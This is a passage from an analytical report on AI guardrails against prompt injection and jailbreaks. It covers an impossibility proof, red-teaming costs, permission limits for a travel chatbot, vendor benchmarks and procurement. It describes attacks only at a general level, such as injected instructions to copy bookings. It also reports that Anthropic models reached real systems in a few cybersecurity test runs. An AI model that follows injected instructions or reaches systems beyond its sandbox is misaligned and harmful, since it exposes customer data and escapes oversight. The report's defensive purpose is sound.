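$$T: \text{ every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits.}$$

There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of $n$ bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, $T$ must be true for infinitely many of them.

Suppose the checker could verify a proof of $T$ for at least one prompt. Somebody could then write a short program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of $T$. The program needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed number for the rest. If $n$ is one million, it might need 20 bits for $n$ and, say, 10,000 for everything else. So a program of about 10,000 bits would output a prompt that supposedly no program of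 a million bits or less can output. This contradiction means the checker can never verify $T$ for any prompt, even when $T$ is true.

Vassilev gives another version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. This version assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible hostile prompts.

The argument so far has a well-known pattern, but the conclusion about guardrails doesn't clearly follow from it. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a request for a bomb recipe without proving anything about program length. It doesn't need to prove harm either, since it could block every text that it can't show to be safe. A guardrail that blocks everything is useless, but it is finite and no prompt gets past it. The conclusion therefore needs the further assumption that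 the guardrail must let legitimate requests through.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides whether a computer may run a program an AI agent has written. If a program's behaviour is what makes it dangerous, the guardrail can block every dangerous program only if it also blocks some harmless ones. This suggests that engineering cannot completely remove the trade-off between detection and false positives. The result is about programs, though, and screening a chatbot's prompts is a different problem.

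### What the proof leaves out

Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it establishes only that a successful prompt exists, not how to find one or how many attempts that would take. The theorem applies equally whether one prompt in a thousand gets past a guardrail or one in a trillion does. An attacker who tries prompts at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get past the first guardrail and about a trillion to get past the second, so only the second would protect a travel company.

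Test results are a much better guide to that cost. At $200 an hour, the rate for expert work implied by FAR.AI's price estimates, the 1,736 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's final version would cost about $347,000. The person who found the one serious vulnerability needed 30 hours, or $6,000. Anthropic can't know in advance which attacker will succeed that quickly, so the lower figure is probably safer to plan with.

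Vassilev's practical conclusion doesn't really depend on the proof. According to a NIST news release, he proposes constant red-teaming, regular updates against newly found attacks, and systems that limit damage and recover quickly after a failure. The goal is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

Large developers already do some of this. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that it has built an automated red-teaming system and compared its findings with those of bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic wanted the system to match or beat all the bounty participants combined and says it did, but this is the company's own assessment.

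A smaller company can at least repeat its tests whenever something changes. Nancy Wang of the password-manager company 1Password recommends automatically running a prepared set of attacks after every model update or change of instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. Such tests would catch a filter that someone accidentally switched off, but they won't find new attacks because the set is fixed.

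Updates are similarly limited, because close variations of a blocked attack may still work and each new rule can add false alarms. Unless the travel company can retrain the guardrail itself, an attack that works today will keep working until the supplier fixes it.

### Limiting what the application can do

The company can do more about the damage. Suppose its chatbot can read all 50,000 current bookings, and an injected instruction to copy them has a 20% chance of getting past the guardrail. If the model follows every instruction that gets through, each attack exposes 10,000 bookings on average. A guardrail that misses only 1% of these instructions would reduce that to 500.

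Now suppose the company keeps the original guardrail but lets the chatbot read only the bookings of the customer who has logged in. If that customer has two bookings, each attack exposes 0.4 bookings on average. Limiting access reduces exposure far more than the better guardrail does, and it takes little work if the database already supports it.

This works because the database checks the customer's login and never reads the prompt. The chatbot can't fetch a record its account isn't authorized to see, however an attacker words the instruction. Vassilev's broad definition of guardrails includes access rights and approval steps, but for this reason they are hard to fit into his conclusion.

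The company can restrict actions in the same way. It could let the chatbot send email only to the address on the customer's account, and require an employee to approve refunds above a certain amount. Each restriction makes the chatbot a little less useful, and employees who approve hundreds of refunds a day may stop reading them before approving them.

Limiting a chatbot's permissions doesn't help when the harm is in the text itself. A chatbot can write abuse or explain how to make a weapon without access to a database, so the company still has to rely on the model's refusals and on filters to prevent such output.

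## Why do buyers adopt guardrails whose robustness is uncertain?

It is often reasonable for a company to buy a guardrail without knowing how it would hold up against a determined attacker, because guardrails are cheap, stop casual misuse, and keep records that auditors want to see. Another explanation is that buyers can't tell strong products from weak ones. The evidence supports both explanations. Buyers have little information to help them choose between products or decide how far to rely on one.

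### When an unproven guardrail is worth its price

Suppose a guardrail costs $P$ a day and detects a share $d$ of hostile requests. Each day it faces $h$ hostile requests that would otherwise succeed, at an average loss of $L$ each, and it wrongly blocks $F$ harmless requests at a cost of $C$ each. It pays for itself if

$$d \ge \frac{P + F C}{h L}.$$

Take the travel company with Amazon's content filters at 45 dollars a day and 2,000 false alarms. Assume that each false alarm costs 5 cents on average, because a few of the blocked customers phone instead, and that 20 hostile requests a day would otherwise succeed at a cost of 20 dollars each. The guardrail then pays for itself if it detects at least

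$$\frac{45 + 2{,}000 \times 0.05}{20 \times 20} \approx 36\%$$

of them. The costs are invented, but they show why a company may not need to know whether the true detection rate is 50% or 90% before it buys. They also show that a cheap guardrail can be expensive to run, since the false alarms here cost more than twice as much as the product.

This reasoning works for frequent, small losses but fails for an attacker who wants the whole customer database and will keep trying, because $d$ then depends on the attacker's skill and patience. Buyers would make a serious mistake if they installed the guardrail and then gave the chatbot more access because it now seems safe.

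### What buyers want from a guardrail

Most statements about buyers' motives come from companies that sell to them. A 2026 survey reported by SecurityBrief UK found that security, governance and compliance were the main barriers to getting AI into production. A guardrail can help a project pass an internal review even if it wouldn't stop a skilled attacker.

Buyers also want the records that guardrails produce. NSS Labs (2026), a product-testing company, describes guardrails as controls that "enforce policy, protect data, and produce audit evidence". SecureIQLab, a rival lab, plans to penalise products that block attacks without logging them, because staff then can't investigate or prove compliance to an auditor (*Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation*, 2026). Logs are useful even if the guardrail is weak, but they contain only the attacks it detected.

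There is little direct testimony from buyers. A reviewer in G2's *Lakera Guard Reviews* likes the product's protection against data leaks and its ease of use, but complains that it is costly and hard to customise. That is one person's opinion, but a Russian ranking for corporate buyers, CNews' *Защита ИИ в корпоративной среде* (2026) ("Protecting AI in the corporate environment"), reflects similar priorities. It scores products on protective functions, logging, performance, and development and support. Its stated criteria include response times for technical support and test results under a load of 10,000 requests a day, but no detection rate.

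### What laws and standards ask for

Some sales material presents guardrails as a legal duty. Shukla's *Top 10 AI Guardrail Solutions for Enterprises in 2026* calls them "a regulatory mandate" and cites the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, giving a start date of 2 August 2026 and fines of up to 7% of global turnover. The EU has since moved the start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 7% maximum applies to banned uses of AI, and the maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is 3%.

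The EU's AI Act does not require companies to buy a guardrail. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist manipulation and to be tested against measures that the developer chooses in advance. These measures apply to the whole system. A chatbot that changes bookings is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the travel company probably has no duty under these rules to test its guardrail.

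In its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025), OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends filtering inputs and outputs, limiting access rights, requiring human approval for risky actions and running regular attack tests. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) suggests red-teaming for prompt injection and regularly checking that security measures still work. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a minimum detection rate or specifies how much effort the attackers in a test should make.

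All three ask for some kind of test, but a company can satisfy that by running a fixed set of old jailbreaks. The OWASP list is also easy to turn into a checklist, since a supplier can claim to cover it with one feature for each of the ten risks. SecureIQLab warns in its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) that "feature checklists, marketing claims, or limited proof-of-concept deployments" are not reliable ways to evaluate these risks.

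### Why weak products can survive

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with second-hand cars as his example. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they'll pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then have less reason to sell, and average quality falls.

A guardrail buyer has a similar problem, because the logs show no alerts whether the product misses every attack or nobody has attacked it. Suppliers therefore have more reason to invest in what buyers can see, such as a good dashboard, than in robustness. The steep fall in guardrail prices fits Akerlof's account, but cheaper computing would explain it just as well.

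Most procurement teams lack the technical expertise to audit an AI system before they buy it, according to Observer's *The New Front Line of A.I. Governance Is Procurement* (2026). Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that Ian Foo, chief technology officer of NSS Labs, calls security claims "just empty promises" without rigorous, repeatable tests. NSS Labs sells such tests, but Amazon, Microsoft and F5, which all sell guardrails, supported the NSS Labs white paper that Foo was promoting.

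### NeuralTrust's test of its own product

Buyers who look for a comparison will often find one that a supplier ran. Waibl and colleagues call existing benchmarks "often vendor-biased". El Qadi (2025), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Detection*, compares a product from the security company NeuralTrust with three cloud guardrails. NeuralTrust updated the comparison in October 2026. (Its product is called Prompt Guard, like Meta's.)

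| Test | NeuralTrust | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, automated attacks caught | 94.9% | 92.0% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 65.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests caught | 63.7% | 67.8% | 54.0% | 35.5% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts flagged | 19.6% | 11.6% | 26.0% | 28.0% |

El Qadi gives the number of automated attacks as 100. A product can't catch 94.9 of 100 prompts, so either the count is wrong or the percentages come from some other calculation. If there were about 100 attacks, NeuralTrust's lead over Google is about three prompts, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead over Amazon and Microsoft is probably too large to be chance.

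The second row combines two NeuralTrust detectors, one for attacks and one for toxic text. The false positive rate in the last row is for the attack detector alone, so a customer who switched on both to get the 95.0% could see more false alarms than the table shows.

The article cites 176,338 prompts, but the four tests with results for rivals contain only 960. Another 122,185 came from NeuralTrust's own live traffic, on which it reports a false positive rate of 0.72%. It reports no rival results on that traffic, so the rate might be ordinary. NeuralTrust also tested July versions of Amazon's and Microsoft's products, but October versions of its own and Google's.

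El Qadi then calculates that, at 10 million prompts a month, the 12-point lead over Amazon means about 1.2 million undetected attacks. That is true only if every prompt is an attack. If one in 1,000 were, as in the travel example, the difference would be about 1,200.

NeuralTrust did publish two tests that Google won, and El Qadi tells readers to look for independent results. But the article claims, without evidence, that the JailbreakBench requests, on which NeuralTrust came first, are more predictive for most companies than HarmBench. The prompts in all four tests are also public, and Lakera, a rival supplier, says such data sets can be used to improve a tool's scores.

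GuardionAI, another supplier, ranks its own product first in *Agent Security Benchmark*, with an F1 of 86%. Microsoft scores 43% and Google 19%, while NeuralTrust put Google well ahead of Microsoft. The two tests use different attacks and measures, so both results could be accurate. But a buyer who saw only one would get the wrong idea about how the cloud products compare.

Another supplier's test shows how the choice of measure can hide a weakness. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that connects companies to other firms' guardrails, tested only one product, Pangea, for prompt injection. Kumar reports in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* that Pangea caught 99% of 200 attacks with a precision of 75%. Catching 198 attacks at that precision means raising 264 alarms, 66 of them false. The test had 200 harmless prompts, so the false positive rate was 33%, which Kumar doesn't report. Many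 of those prompts were questions about security, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

### Contract terms that limit testing

AWS's service terms allow customers to publish tests of its services if they disclose everything needed to repeat the tests and let Amazon publish tests of their own products in return. Disclosure lets other people check the results, but it also seems to rule out publishing scores from a secret set of prompts. CeSIA used such a set to try to stop developers from tuning their products to BELLS.

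Some AI companies are stricter. Luma AI, which makes video-generation tools, bans publishing benchmarks in its terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks*. ConductAtlas labels this type of clause "common" and counts it on 281 of 352 platforms. But it also counts 4,244 other provisions of the same type, about 12 per platform, so the category must include much more than bans on benchmarks.

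Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that leading AI companies' terms prohibit outside safety research, and that researchers who do it risk losing their accounts. This finding concerns models more than guardrails, but anyone who tests a guarded chatbot with forbidden requests is also sending them to the model behind it.

These terms may discourage some testers, but they can't be the main reason buyers know so little. Researchers have published test results, many of them unflattering, for named guardrails from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Lakera.

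### Products that change after the test

Even a fair test score may apply to a version that the supplier no longer runs. Observer notes that AI suppliers make rolling updates after a contract is signed, and customers often can't negotiate over them. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a test of 19 guardrail models, found that newer models covered a broader range of risks but sometimes performed worse on common ones.

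Customers can sometimes find out which version they are using. Lakera's service reports its model version with each verdict only if the developer requests it, according to Mozilla.ai's page on *Lakera Guard*. The threshold can change separately. Lakera's project settings control the detectors and thresholds, according to *ai-lakera-guard*, Apache APISIX's documentation for a gateway plug-in. An employee could therefore loosen the filter without changing the gateway's configuration.

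The supplier may not have to pay if the product fails. Observer reports that suppliers' contracts for AI agents increasingly exclude liability for AI-related harms. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* found that all five AI developers it examined already supplied their products "as is", without any warranty.

### No recognised certificate

No widely recognised certificate exists for a guardrail's robustness, though one could spare buyers from running their own tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Lakera Guard* uses a yes-or-no questionnaire about which security controls exist. It can help a buyer check how Lakera runs its service, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the guardrail catches. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK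 government was still considering how to support a market for outside AI assessors.

In March 2026, NSS Labs (2026) announced a testing programme and said that nobody had validated guardrails through standardised independent testing. Two days later, SecureIQLab announced what it called the first independent methodology. Both companies overlook academic comparisons such as GuardBench, though those don't certify products.

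NSS Labs won't show suppliers all its test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to prepare. NSS Labs (2026) also plans to test each product on the features its supplier documents, without naming a single winner. That is fair to specialised products, but buyers will have to check which features a good result covers.

SecureIQLab planned to test up to 20 suppliers in 32 scenarios. *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), an entry on the site of AMTSO, a standards body for security testing, gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date, but no results appear to be public. The plan includes an opt-out policy, and if the weakest suppliers use it, the published results will make the market look better than it is.

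SecureIQLab has published results for 12 products that protect websites and also have some defences for language models. Nine scored 100% against prompt injection, while the lowest score was 35%. A buyer could use these results to rule out the very weak product, but not to choose among the nine. The lab left these results out of its overall security score, so a buyer who looked only at that score wouldn't see the 35%.

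### What a buyer could demand

The travel company could ask for four things. The costs below are rough estimates that assume $200 an hour for a security specialist and $40 for other staff.

A buyer should start with a named version and threshold, since a test score is useless if it belongs to another version or setting. Recording both with every verdict might take a developer a few hours to set up. A small customer probably can't make Google freeze a hosted product, but it can ask for notice of changes. The National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) recommends asking about this and the results of any red-teaming before signing. A model that the customer downloads and runs itself stays the same until the customer replaces it.

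The company also needs detection and false positive rates on its own traffic. Running 10,000 ordinary messages through the guardrail costs at most a few dollars. If it wrongly flags 2% of them, staff can read the 200 or so flagged messages in under two hours, and the estimated false positive rate will be accurate to about 0.3 percentage points.

Detection is harder to measure, because those 10,000 messages may contain only ten attacks, and finding the ones the guardrail missed would mean reading every message. A specialist could instead prepare 400 hostile prompts suited to the chatbot. At three minutes per prompt, this would cost $4,000. For a guardrail that catches 80% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

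A test by an adaptive attacker shows how much work it takes to bypass a guardrail. The contract should state the budget, the goal and what the attacker can see. At $200 an hour, a 40-hour test would cost $8,000. If the tester reaches another customer's booking in six hours, the company knows that a similar attack costs about $1,200. If the tester fails, the company has learned only that this person, using these methods, could not do it in 40 hours.

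SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that testers record the exact version and configuration, so that the customer can later find out whether a fault affected its results. Isolation also matters if the attacker is an AI agent. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems.

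Finally, the company should retest after every update. Repeating the traffic test with the same prompts would cost less than $100, mostly for reading alarms. The test would probably reveal a ten-point fall in detection but could miss a three-point one. The company should also add new prompts occasionally, because a hosted supplier sees every test prompt and could train on them. For AI applications in general, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* recommends an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes.

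| Demand | What it would reveal | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named version and threshold | Whether a score belongs to the product in use | Under $500 |
| Rates on the company's own traffic | Everyday false alarms, and detection of known kinds of attack | About $4,100 |
| Adaptive attacker, 40 hours | The effort a skilled attacker needs | $8,000 |
| Retest after each update | Whether an update made the product worse | Under $100 each time |

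With monthly updates, the first year would cost just under $14,000. That is nearly ten times what the travel company would pay Google for a year of Model Armor. A small company might therefore sensibly skip the adaptive attacker and spend the money on limiting what its chatbot can do. But if every customer makes that choice, nobody finds out how strong the product is. A group of customers could share the cost of one test if they use the same version and the supplier's terms let them share the results.
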